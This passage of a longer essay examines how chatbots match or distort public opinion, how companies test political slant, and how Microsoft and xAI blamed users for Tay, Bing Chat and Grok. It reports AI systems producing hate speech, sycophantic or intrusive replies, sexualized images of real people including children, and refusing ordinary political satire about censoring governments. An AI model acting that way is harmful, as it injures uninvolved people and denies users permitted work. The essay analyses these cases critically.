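The newer model was a worse match for everybody, including liberals, but the drop was smallest for liberals and high earners. The match worsened partly because the model had become far more certain. It typically put more than 99% of the probability on one answer, such as approving of President Joe Biden. On a question that splits people 60/40, a model that certain can't score above 0.61 even when it picks the majority answer. Santurkar and colleagues say it almost embodied a caricature of liberals, because it gave their most common opinion and left out their disagreements.

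AI21's model with similar training stayed close to the company's other models, so post-training doesn't always have this effect. OpenAI's newer models answered like people who were liberal, well-educated and not very religious, a group much like the raters OpenAI had described in an earlier paper. Santurkar and colleagues don't claim that the raters caused the shift, since the data behind OpenAI's products are not public.

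All nine models' answers poorly matched those of people aged 65 and over, widowed people, Mormons and people who often attend religious services. Almost none of the raters in OpenAI's paper were 65 or older. But models without post-training matched these groups poorly too, so the choice of raters can't fully explain the mismatch.

Companies have long since replaced these models, so the scores are weak evidence about the chatbots of late 2026. But *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still lists this set of questions, OpinionQA, as one of two widely used tests of whether models match the distribution of public opinion.

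### Opinions in other countries

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) presents the other test, GlobalOpinionQA, which has 2,556 questions from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey. The researchers worked at Anthropic and tested one of its models. Their score compares the probability of each answer but ignores the order of the answers, so it isn't comparable with the scores above.

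The model's answers were closest to those of people in the US, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries, but they could still be far from American opinion. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%. In the surveys, 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose the economy.

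Asking the questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not bring the model's answers closer to those of people who speak these languages. Naming a country did, but the model tended to exaggerate that country's views. About 31% of Russians say that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, as do about 31% of Americans, while 42% of Russians call it acceptable. The model answered "unacceptable" 0.8% of the time by default and 73.9% of the time when asked how a Russian would respond. Its explanation was that Russians have traditional family values and that Orthodox Christianity forbids sex outside marriage.

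The researchers also varied the amount of post-training and were surprised to find that it hardly affected whose opinions the model resembled. Post-training therefore does not always produce the shift that Santurkar and colleagues found in OpenAI's models.

### Three ways to match a divided public

Three chatbots could all be said to match a public that splits 60/40 on a yes-or-no question. One tells every user that about 60% of people say yes. Another answers yes in 60% of its conversations and no in the rest. A third always answers yes, because most people do.

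On the Santurkar score, the chatbot that varies its answer gets 1.00 and the one that always sides with the majority gets 0.60. The test can't score the chatbot that reports the split, because it measures only which answer a model picks. The same model can vary its answer or always side with the majority, depending only on whether the developer samples its answers or always takes the most likely one, as with the surgeon who was always "his".

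A pollster wants to know how opinion is split. A chatbot that reports the split is the most convenient, provided its figures are right. A chatbot that varies its answers to match the split can supply the same information, but the pollster has to ask it many times.

A voter deciding on a ballot measure gets little from any of these ways of matching the polls. If the chatbot varies its answer, her advice depends on chance, and she can't tell from her conversation that her neighbor got the opposite advice. Reporting how the public is split is at least accurate, but it doesn't tell her why people disagree. Stephanie Brandl and colleagues tested popular chatbots with a questionnaire from the 2022 Danish election and found that all of them favored certain parties when asked whom to vote for, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026). The chatbots were centrist or left of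 center. A chatbot that matched the Danish public perfectly would recommend each party in proportion to its votes, whatever the user believed, and that would be no better as advice.

Someone who asks what is true needs evidence, but none of the three chatbots gives any. Their answers will be right only as often as the public is.

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, give names to some of these possibilities. Two of them, Liwei Jiang and Yejin Choi, had worked on Delphi, which behaved much like the chatbot that always sides with the majority. They now set out three ways in which a model could do justice to disagreement:

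- Distributional pluralism: the model gives each answer as often as some population does.
- Overton pluralism: the model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of policies that the public considers acceptable at a given time.
- Steerable pluralism: the model answers from a perspective that someone has specified, such as a culture or a school of philosophy.

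Distributional pluralism suits research that simulates a population, but it makes a model express common opinions often, even when they are harmful. It also needs a target population, and Sorensen and colleagues ask whose opinions a general product like ChatGPT would match. Steering a model toward a group's views can make it stereotype that group, as in the Russian example, and steering it toward a user's own views can make it sycophantic.

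Overton pluralism looks best for the voter, but somebody still has to decide which answers are reasonable, and a model that lists a fringe view beside a well-supported one creates a false balance. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that the model could state how much support each answer has, so the voter would see the split in opinion that a pollster reports as well as the arguments. They thought 2024 models were bad at this. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train even a small model to give several perspectives in one answer.

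### Simulated respondents

If a model could answer questions the way a 70-year-old widow in Utah would, a pollster could try out a questionnaire in an afternoon without paying respondents. Santurkar and colleagues tested whether models can do this by telling them to answer 500 contentious questions as a member of one of 22 groups. Most models then gave answers somewhat closer to that group's, but they still did worse on the groups they had matched badly before.

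A model predicts people's answers better when it has more information about each person. In "Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People" (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues gave a model transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans and had it predict their answers to a long-running national survey. The model was about 85% as accurate as the participants were at reproducing their own answers two weeks later. The researchers had to interview everyone first, so the method can extend a survey but can't replace one.

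Simulations based only on a group label do less well. In "Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups" (2025), Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson compared models' answers with those of real people. They found that a model told to answer as a member of a group could sound more like an outsider's idea of the group than like its members, and that the model's answers varied too little.

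A model could match the polls on every question and still simulate the public poorly, because people's opinions on different issues are correlated. Suppose half the public wants stricter gun laws, half wants legal abortion, and these are nearly all the same people. A model that answers each question independently will match both polls. But a quarter of its simulated people will want both stricter gun laws and a ban on abortion, a combination that hardly any real people hold. A campaign that used the simulation to look for persuadable voters would overestimate their number by millions.

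### Should a chatbot share the public's opinions?

The best argument for matching is that a few companies nobody elected have the power to decide how chatbots discuss politics with a very large number of people. Andrew Hall, a political scientist at Stanford, writes in *AI’s Political Architecture* that until there are better tools, "tech executives are effectively left to decide the ideological direction" of their models. Public opinion is a standard from outside the company, and anyone can check a model against a poll. A company that followed this standard could cite the polls if a government or an owner wanted the model to lean one way.

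One objection to matching polls is that majorities make mistakes. Their agreement on a moral question is evidence only if they judge reliably and independently, which was already a problem for Delphi. Matching polls also disadvantages minorities, because a group that makes up 2% of the population supplies only 2% of the answers, even to questions about how others should treat it. A chatbot that always sides with the majority would leave out the group's views wherever they differ from the majority's.

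Public opinion also changes. According to Gallup, in 1996 27% of Americans thought the law should recognize same-sex marriages, and by the early 2020s about 70% did. A chatbot matched to the 1996 poll would have argued against recognition in most conversations. If enough people had used such a chatbot, it might have slowed the change, and later polls would partly have measured its influence.

The argument about power is a good reason not to let companies decide alone, but it doesn't follow that a poll should decide instead. Democracies don't settle everything by poll, and they protect some rights from the majority. A company can limit its own influence by publishing its instructions to the model, presenting the main arguments on contested questions and letting outsiders test the result. Santurkar and colleagues offered their score as a way to find groups that a model represents badly, and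 they warned developers against trying to maximize it.

### Questions with a right answer

The case for matching is weakest on questions of fact. If 40% of people believe something false, a chatbot that matches the polls perfectly will repeat it 40% of the time when asked about it, which gives those people no say over the company that runs the chatbot.

Forecasts are useful for studying this because the right answer eventually becomes known. *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, which reported the correlation of 0.87 between models' errors and people's, used 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people predict events. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all tended to overestimate the chance that events would happen. On technology questions that resolved before ChatGPT came out, people had overestimated that chance by 25 percentage points on average, and the models overestimated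 it by almost the same amount.

The correlation of 0.87 is based on average errors in only five topics, such as health and economics, and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. For questions resolved after ChatGPT's launch, the correlation was −0.28, based on even fewer questions. The study calls this analysis suggestive, and it is weaker support for the mirror defense than a correlation of 0.87 would normally be.

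There is stronger evidence that the models resemble one another. Across all 568 questions, the errors of each pair of models had a correlation of 0.77 on average, so asking a second chatbot is of little help in checking the first one's forecast.

The models were also much less accurate than the people. The study used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where 0 is perfect and always forecasting 50% gives 0.25. The Metaculus community scored 0.084 and the best model 0.161, even though the models may have seen some of the outcomes in training. A model can copy the direction of people's errors and still be less accurate than they are. All three models are now old, and newer ones may forecast better.

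Chatbots also make plain factual errors. Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions about the news to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok and found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of their answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). A test of political slant would miss an error such as a wrong polling date, because it favors neither party.

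### Testing for political slant

In the largest study of how people perceive the slant of models' answers to political questions, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall gave 24 models questions on 30 political topics. They showed the answers in pairs to 10,007 Americans, without naming the models, and asked how slanted the answers were. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favored Democratic views, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). Respondents rated Google's models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. On 18 of the 30 questions, they saw nearly every model as left-leaning, the Stanford Graduate School of Business reports. Simply instructing the models to be neutral reduced the perceived slant, especially among Republicans.

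The Washington Post borrowed the study's questions to test six newer models, as described by Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* The models had to answer in 30 words or fewer, and a reporter recorded whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. These are the shares of answers with only left-leaning arguments, from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*:

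| Model | Only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab's Arya | 50% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| xAI's Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Gemini gave both sides in the other 93% of its answers, and Claude did so in 57%. OpenAI said it couldn't replicate the results. Anthropic objected that most people don't use Claude this way and that Claude usually has more room for context. Thirty words is a tight limit, but Gemini usually fit both sides into it.

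Left-leaning answers can agree or disagree with majority opinion. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek's model argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades. But GPT-5.5 also endorsed electing the president by popular vote, which most Americans have favored in polls for years. The Post's test counts both answers as left-leaning, so it can't show how well a model represents the public. The Decoder adds that on some topics the right-leaning position conflicts with the scientific consensus, and there balance would make the answer worse.

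The results give the mirror defense some support. Gab, a right-wing social network, says it built Arya on "conservative principles", and Elon Musk promotes Grok as an alternative to "woke" AI, yet both models leaned left more often than right. The Decoder suggests that Grok learned from the same data as other chatbots, or from those chatbots' answers. If so, much of the slant comes from a source the companies share. But Gemini shows that a company can avoid most of that slant. Grok's answer on transgender rights was entirely right-leaning, in line with Musk's position, and The Decoder takes this as a sign that someone at xAI intervened. If a company can change its model's answer on one topic, it can't easily blame the web for the answers it doesn't change.

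### What the companies count as neutral

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published their own tests, and neither compares a model with the public. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics, each phrased in five ways that range from charged liberal to charged conservative. Another model grades the answers for five faults:

1. dismissing the user's view
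2. amplifying the user's slant
3. stating a political opinion as the model's own
4. covering only one side when there are several legitimate ones
5. refusing to discuss politics without a good reason

OpenAI reported about 30% less bias in its GPT-5 models than in earlier ones. The models still showed moderate bias on charged prompts, and more on charged liberal prompts than on charged conservative ones. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That percentage makes bias look rarer than it is among political responses, because the total includes responses such as recipes and computer code. If one response in 1,000 were political, 0.01% of all responses would equal a tenth of the political ones.

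Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses pairs of requests from opposite sides, such as one for an essay defending the Democrats' health policy and one for an essay defending the Republicans'. Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades whether the model helps equally with both. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 scored 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95%, GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. Anthropic separately measured how often each model mentions opposing views and how often it refuses. Even Opus 4.1, which mentioned opposing views most often, did so in only 46% of its answers.

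A model used as a grader may not be neutral. Anthropic found that GPT-5 agreed with Claude's grades 92% of the time, while human graders agreed with each other 85% of the time. That shows consistency, but two models could share a slant, as the forecasting models shared their errors. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models often labeled neutral news articles as left-leaning and recognized 19% of far-left content but only 2% of far-right content. Sorting articles is a different task from grading essays, but the result is a reason to keep people involved in the grading.

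Claude and Grok did well on Anthropic's test, but later versions of both gave one-sided answers to 40% or more of the Post's questions. Besides covering different versions, the tests used different kinds of prompts. A model can write equally good essays for both parties on request and still take a side when asked a plain question.

"Neutral" can describe quite different behavior. On the death penalty, a model that matched the American public would usually argue in favor. A model that gave both sides would present the arguments for and against at similar length, although more Americans support the death penalty than oppose it. A model could also decline to answer, which OpenAI counts as bias unless there is a good reason, Anthropic records as a refusal, and Santurkar and colleagues leave out of the score. A company can choose the definition its model does best on, and the 2025 executive order's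 demand for "ideological neutrality" doesn't settle which one is right.

Hall told the Post that people preferred neutral answers even to answers that agreed with their own party. This favors giving both sides, but doing so can make an idea look more respectable than it is. When the Post asked whether the US should conquer new territory for its resources, only Gemini offered an argument in favor. Ceren Budak, who studies technology and polarization at the University of Michigan, considers neutrality only one value among several and worries more about harm to vulnerable people. For contested policies, giving both sides and stating how much support each has seems the fairest default, but conquest for resources is not such a case.

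### Where governments censor speech

The argument for matching the public assumes that people can say what they think. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (Oversight Board, July 2026) found that models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI were significantly less likely to criticize governments that punish criticism than to criticize freer ones. Meta funds the Oversight Board to review its content decisions.

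The Oversight Board tested ten models from those five companies and xAI. It requested things like protest flyers and satirical poems, always in English and from an internet address in Australia, according to its *An Export We Don’t Want*. The restrictive countries were Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about restrictive countries and 14% of those about permissive ones, according to The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech*. Claude, for instance, wrote pamphlets against Donald Trump and King Charles III but not against the king of Thailand or China's leader.

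Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* reports that the models were also more likely to advise users against protesting in the restrictive countries. Some of this advice could be sensible, since a protester in Saudi Arabia risks prison. But that risk doesn't explain why models refused to write a satirical poem for someone in Australia.

The Board couldn't determine the cause. It suggested that the models might have absorbed biases from their training data, or that the companies might have weighed their legal risks, according to the Associated Press' *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026). The cause matters to the mirror defense because refusals learned from the data would reflect a record that governments have edited, but the models aren't reflecting anyone's opinion if the companies made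 them cautious to protect themselves.

A study in *Nature* in May 2026 supports the second possibility for other languages. Hannah Waight, a sociologist at the University of Oregon, and her colleagues asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. It answered in English that China is generally not considered one, and in Chinese that this depends on how one defines democracy. The researchers found no evidence that governments had set out to influence chatbots, but state media and censorship shape the Chinese text available for models to learn from. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, August 2026) contrasts the Board's findings with a proposal from the US Federal Trade Commission about companies that secretly train models to distort factual answers for ideological reasons. Calvert considers the Commission's concern speculative and the problem the Board found real. A rule against deliberate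 distortion would also miss bias that a model picked up from censored text without its developer intending it.

Polls have this problem too. Suppose 60% of a country's people oppose their government, but only a tenth of those opponents dare to tell a pollster. The poll will show 6% opposition. A model that gives the critical answer 6% of the time will score 1.00 against the poll but 0.46 against people's actual views. Nobody could detect the difference from the published data, so a developer who cited the perfect score would be repeating the government's version of public opinion.

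Matching was supposed to give the public, rather than companies, power over political answers. Where speech is censored, it gives that power to the censor, and the Board's results suggest that this can affect users in countries where the censor has no authority. Carlos Carrasco-Farré, a machine learning researcher at Esade Business School in Barcelona, told the Associated Press that developers could at least stop treating thousands of copies of one official story as independent voices. They could also test their models in several languages, but neither step would recover what people were afraid to write down.

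## Tay, Bing and Grok, and the claim that users made them do it

A chatbot's output depends on what its user types as well as its training, so a company can also say that a bad answer reflects the user. Microsoft gave this explanation in 2016 and 2023, and Elon Musk and his AI company, xAI, gave it in 2025 and 2026. Users did provoke many of the outputs, but the companies also described instructions, features and missing limits that no user controlled.

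### Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot for people aged 18 to 24, on Twitter on March 23, 2016. It imitated the way young Americans wrote online. Within a day it was posting racist remarks and denying the Holocaust, and Microsoft took it offline. The company deleted as many as 96,000 tweets, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets* (2016).

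A Microsoft spokesperson first blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills", as quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. On March 25, Peter Lee, who ran the company's research division, published an apology, *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016). Lee also blamed a coordinated attack, which he said had exploited a vulnerability, but he admitted to a "critical oversight" and wrote, "We take full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time."

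Tay posted some of the offensive tweets because users asked it to repeat what they had written, but it composed others itself. For example, a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, without mentioning Hitler or totalitarianism, and Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism".

PCWorld reported that many people believed Tay also learned the phrases it repeated and reused them later, but Lee didn't explain how the attack worked. If they were right, Tay could repeat one user's phrase to another who had asked for nothing of the kind, and the reply would reflect a user outside the conversation.

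According to the BBC's *Tay*, the episode confirmed that "people on the internet can be cruel". That is true of the people who attacked Tay, but a group working together to provoke a chatbot is a poor sample of internet users.

Microsoft had some reason for confidence because its chatbot XiaoIce was already popular in China. But Twitter's problems were already public. A year earlier, its chief executive, Dick Costolo, had told employees in a leaked memo that the company was terrible at dealing with abuse and trolls. In his apology, Lee came close to admitting that Microsoft was negligent by Stinson's definition.

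### Bing Chat

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, using a model from OpenAI. Some early users got hostile or intrusive replies. *Bing Unbound* describes a conversation in which a New York Times reporter asked the chatbot about its inner desires. The chatbot said it loved him and told him, "You're married, but you love me."

After a week of public testing, Microsoft gave two explanations for Bing's behavior in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*. In sessions of 15 or more questions, the model could lose track of which question it was answering. It also sometimes tried to "respond or reflect in the tone in which it is being asked". Microsoft said this took a lot of prompting, so most users wouldn't encounter it.

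The second explanation is a mirror defense, but it doesn't fit the reporter's conversation well. He had asked probing questions about psychology, and the reply was a declaration of love, which didn't match his questions even if they set off the change in tone.

The way the product worked suggests why long conversations were risky. For each reply, as Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) explains, the system sent the model four things:

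1. the user's latest message
2. the recent conversation
3. a set of standing instructions written by Microsoft
4. top search results

The recent conversation includes the chatbot's own replies, so an odd reply can influence the next one. Suppose each reply is 10% more emotional than the message before it, and the user then matches the chatbot's tone. The conversation is about 1.6 times as emotional as at the start after five exchanges (1.1⁵), and about 4.2 times after 15 (1.1¹⁵). Real conversations don't follow a formula, but small exaggerations can compound in this way even if the user never makes the conversation more emotional.

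Microsoft's main fix was to limit users to five exchanges per session and 50 a day, and to clear the model's record of the conversation after each session. Microsoft said in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* that most people found their answer within five exchanges and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Even if Microsoft counted questions and replies separately, 50 messages is 25 exchanges. Trouble could start at 15 exchanges, so more than 1% of conversations were probably long enough for it. Microsoft later relaxed the limits slightly and let users choose between more precise and more creative answers.

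Microsoft said in its defense that internal testing wouldn't typically find such "long and intricate chat sessions", and that it had opened the product to a limited group to discover them. This is a fair argument for a limited release. It is less convincing as a claim that nobody could have known, since Microsoft had been testing the underlying model since the late summer of 2022 and could have had a few employees chat with it for two hours. In an April 2023 account, Microsoft said it had begun using a second program to hold simulated conversations with Bing and check them for harmful content.

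### Grok's antisemitic posts

Grok, xAI's chatbot, replies publicly to users who tag it on X, Musk's social network. In July 2025 an account under the name Cindy Steinberg called children killed in a flood in Texas "future fascists". A user asked Grok which 20th-century figure would be best suited to deal with such posts, and it answered, "Adolf Hitler, no question". It then suggested that people with surnames like Steinberg kept turning up in extreme left-wing activism. TIME reported these exchanges in *Elon Musk’s AI Company Apologizes Over Chatbot Grok’s ‘Horrific’ Antisemitic Posts* (2025). Grok also called itself "MechaHitler".

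Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate. xAI attributed less to users in the explanation it published a few days after the posts. It said an update had been live for 16 hours and "deprecated code" had made Grok susceptible to posts by X users, including extremist ones. Willison (2025) reproduces the three instructions that xAI identified as the cause. Grok was to tell it like it is and not be afraid to offend people who are politically correct; to understand a post's tone, context and language and "Reflect that in your response"; and to reply like a human and be engaging.

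According to xAI, these lines led Grok to set aside its values to engage the user, and to reinforce hate speech already in the thread. The company found them through ablations, experiments in which engineers remove one part of a system at a time and see whether the behavior changes. This is good evidence that users' posts weren't enough by themselves to cause the behavior.

Grok did reflect what users wrote, but it did so because someone at xAI had written that behavior into its instructions. Calling the code "deprecated" doesn't change who wrote it. The user who asked about historical figures also didn't name Hitler. The question was plainly leading, but a chatbot can respond to such a question by naming Churchill or declining to answer.

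xAI also said that the cause was independent of the underlying language model. The ablations can't establish that. They show that the instructions were necessary, but a model trained to resist such instructions might never have praised Hitler, so the training may have been necessary too.

The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* calls the explanation a flimsy excuse and blames Musk's efforts to build his politics into Grok. Its evidence is that Grok 4 searched for Musk's posts when answering questions on topics such as abortion and immigration. The searches show that Musk's opinions could influence Grok, but not that they produced these posts. The replacement instructions still encouraged politically incorrect claims if Grok could support them with empirical evidence, and told it not to engage directly with users trying to provoke it.

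xAI could easily have foreseen that some posts on X would contain hate speech, and that a chatbot told to match their tone might produce more. It also had a warning two months earlier, when Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. The company attributed that to an unauthorized change to Grok's instructions, so it knew that a few lines of instructions could do a lot of damage.

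### Sexualized pictures of real people

In December 2025 xAI made Grok's tools for generating and editing images available to all users. People soon began to upload or reply to photos of women and have Grok undress the women or put them in sexual poses. The originals were ordinary photos that people had posted online, according to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*. Some of the pictures were of children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, for a figure of at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images.

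As criticism grew, a user of X compared Grok to a pen: "A pen doesn't decide what gets written. The person holding it does." According to Soap Central's *We’re not kidding*, Musk replied that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Rediff's *Anyone using Grok to make illegal content will* (2026) reports that he wrote this a day after India's government told X to remove such content or face legal action. X's safety account repeated Musk's warning and said that the platform removes illegal material and suspends the accounts responsible. *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* notes that the statement contained no apology for what Grok could do.

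In January the company stopped people who didn't pay from generating or editing images through Grok on X, and it announced limits on editing photos of real people into revealing clothes. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, says the first change "simply made that generation profitable" and the announcement was misleading, because people could still make such pictures in Grok's separate app and website. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) covered an investigation that found explicit pictures still on the platform.

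The company's one reasonable answer to Jones's first complaint is that paying customers leave billing details, which makes them easier for the police to trace and perhaps more careful. But this can at best deter some of them, and it does little for a woman whose picture a paying customer has already altered.

### Lawsuits and new laws

Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok in January. On November 23, 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies under state consumer protection laws (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each willful violation. Jones argues that weak safeguards "were not a failure but a feature". He says most large AI developers had built their products so they couldn't make sexualized images, while xAI advertised a "spicy mode" and instructed Grok to assume good intent.

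The developer, xAI (since renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence), replied that "bad actors" had misused the tool and that it had promptly tightened its protections. The lawsuits rely heavily on news reports, and no court has yet tested their claims.

In Britain, Labour MP Jess Asato sued xAI in the High Court in June for misuse of private information and breach of data protection law. Users had made sexualized pictures of her after she criticized Musk and Grok. Her lawyers argue that the way xAI built and trained Grok made the pictures possible (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*).

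In July xAI itself sued a Grok user, a South Carolina man whom police had arrested on charges of sexually exploiting minors. The company accuses him of breaking its terms of service by evading Grok's safeguards to make child sexual abuse material. This seems to be the first time an AI company has sued a user over its own system's output, according to Stanciuc's *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (2026). xAI could win this case and still lose the others, because whether he broke its terms is a separate question from whether xAI took reasonable care to protect the people in the pictures.

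The British regulator Ofcom (2026) published an update on its Grok investigation in October. The European Commission's investigation was still open in early December. It concerns the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks they create. Vergnolle studied X's three annual risk reports and found that none assessed Grok, although it was built into the platform. In one, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites internal documents reported by the Washington Post, according to which Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users late that year.

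A European ban on AI "nudification" took effect on December 2, 2026. It covers systems made to produce sexual images of people without their consent, and systems that a company puts on the market without reasonable measures to prevent such images, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). Under the second rule, a developer whose system produces such an image at a user's request still has to show that it made reasonable efforts to prevent it.

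### More than one cause

| Episode | What users supplied | What the developer supplied | What it could have foreseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | Phrases to repeat and deliberate provocation | The ability to repeat anything, the wording of other replies, a public account | Trolls on Twitter |
| Bing Chat | Long, probing conversations | Standing instructions, and a model that saw its own earlier replies | Some people chatting for hours |
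| Grok's posts | Hateful posts and leading questions | Instructions to match a post's tone and be engaging | Hate speech on X |
| Grok's pictures | Photos and requests to sexualize them | The editing tool, its weak limits, publication on X | Some requests to undress people |

A common legal test of causation is whether the harm would have happened without a certain act. A sexualized picture on X needed both a user who asked for it and a system that would make it, so both were causes. Shares of responsibility don't have to add up to 100%, because the user and the developer could each have prevented all of the harm. Showing that the user was fully to blame therefore doesn't remove the developer's responsibility.

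In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré described a principle that helps the companies more: we usually trace a harm back to the last person who brought it about freely and deliberately, and go no further. If someone buys matches and burns down a house, we blame the arsonist, not the shop. The users who had Grok undress strangers acted freely and intended the result.

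But the principle has an exception for people whose job includes guarding against such acts. In 1962 seven young offenders on a trip to an English island escaped at night while the officers in charge of them slept, and damaged a yacht. The yacht's owners sued the government, which replied that the boys had done the damage. In 1970 Britain's highest court allowed the claim to go ahead. The officers' job was to guard against an escape. A company that offers a public image editor, knowing that some people will use it to humiliate others, is in a similar position. The case against xAI is weaker in one way, because xAI had no custody of its users.

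Foreseeing misuse can't be enough to make a company liable, though. If only one in 100,000 of Grok's monthly users asked for such a picture, that would be 835 people, so some misuse was practically certain. The same is true of kitchen knives. What matters is whether the company could have prevented it at a reasonable cost. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand put this as a formula, by which someone is negligent for not taking a precaution if

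B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Strictly, P × L should be the harm that the precaution would prevent. A blunt kitchen knife would be useless, so B is very high. For Bing, B was low, since most people never needed a sixth question.

### Pens, cameras and word processors

The comparison with a pen is better than its critics usually admit. Someone can use Microsoft Word to write a blackmail letter, and nobody thinks Microsoft wrote it. Most people would be appalled if Word scanned their letters and blocked them from saving the nasty ones. People can also take abusive pictures with a camera, but a camera that screened each picture before taking it would get in the way of doctors, artists and war reporters. The person using a tool knows what they are using it for, and the maker usually doesn't. Holding makers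 liable for every abuse would give them a reason to sell worse tools to everyone.

American courts accept a version of this argument in copyright cases. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled that Sony wasn't liable for people who used its Betamax video recorders to copy films illegally, because the machines had substantial lawful uses. Grok's image tools also have plenty of lawful uses. But in 2005, in a case about the file-sharing company Grokster, the court held that a company is liable if it distributes a product with the aim of promoting its unlawful use. "Spicy mode" doesn't prove such an aim, since adults can lawfully make sexual pictures of imaginary people. If Virginia can show that xAI marketed Grok's willingness to sexualize real people, the comparison with Betamax will be much harder to sustain.

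The comparison with Word is weakest where the system composes the output. Someone who writes a libel in Word supplies every word, whereas someone who asks Grok to undress a woman in a photo supplies only a sentence, and the model works out what to draw. Grok is more like a commercial artist who accepts such a commission. The customer is at fault, but so is the artist, who can't claim to be merely the customer's tool. Since Grok isn't a person, the artist's share of the blame falls on the company that runs it. The tweets in which Tay repeated users' words are closer to the Word case, because those users did supply every word.

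Even then, Word wouldn't have published them. Tay repeated the phrases from its own account, where they reflected on Microsoft, and Grok posted its pictures publicly on X. A court might treat such posts as the company's own words, as the Munich court did with Google's summaries. Bing's replies went only to the user, so they were more like a private document, at least until the user shared them.

The scale of AI output also matters. People could fake nude photos before AI, but the skill and time required limited how many they made. Tay's deleted tweets alone averaged more than one a second over a full day. No company's staff could have read them all before they appeared, which is a reason to limit what such a system can post rather than to excuse it.

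A camera maker can't change a camera after selling it, but Microsoft and xAI run their chatbots on their own computers and can change them for everyone at once. Microsoft capped Bing's conversations within two weeks of launch, and xAI removed the faulty instructions in days. However, a strict filter may block medical pictures or swimwear advertisements, much as Gemini refused harmless prompts after Google made it too cautious. A developer that releases a model for anyone to download is more like the camera maker because it can't take the model back, though it can still decide what to release.

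### People who asked for nothing

The reporter who talked to Bing had a strange and unpleasant evening, but he was an adult testing a new product and could stop whenever he liked. It is fair to say that people who knowingly push a chatbot to extremes accept some risk of a disturbing answer. That reasoning doesn't apply to well-meaning users who are harmed because a chatbot agrees with them too readily.

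The claim that users made the chatbots do it doesn't cover third parties. A user may be to blame for a request, but can't consent to the result on a stranger's behalf. Cindy Steinberg, who works for a charity for people in pain, had to explain publicly that she hadn't written the posts about the flood victims. She had never asked Grok anything, and neither had most of the women whose photos it altered. Asato had criticized Grok in public, but criticizing a product isn't consenting to what its users do with it.

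Blaming the users also does little to protect these people. Many of the users are anonymous or live abroad, and punishing one of them doesn't stop the rest from making the same picture. This may be why Asato has asked the High Court for damages and for "effective and permanent technical measures", which only the company can put in place.

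## GPT-4o and chatbots that agree with their users

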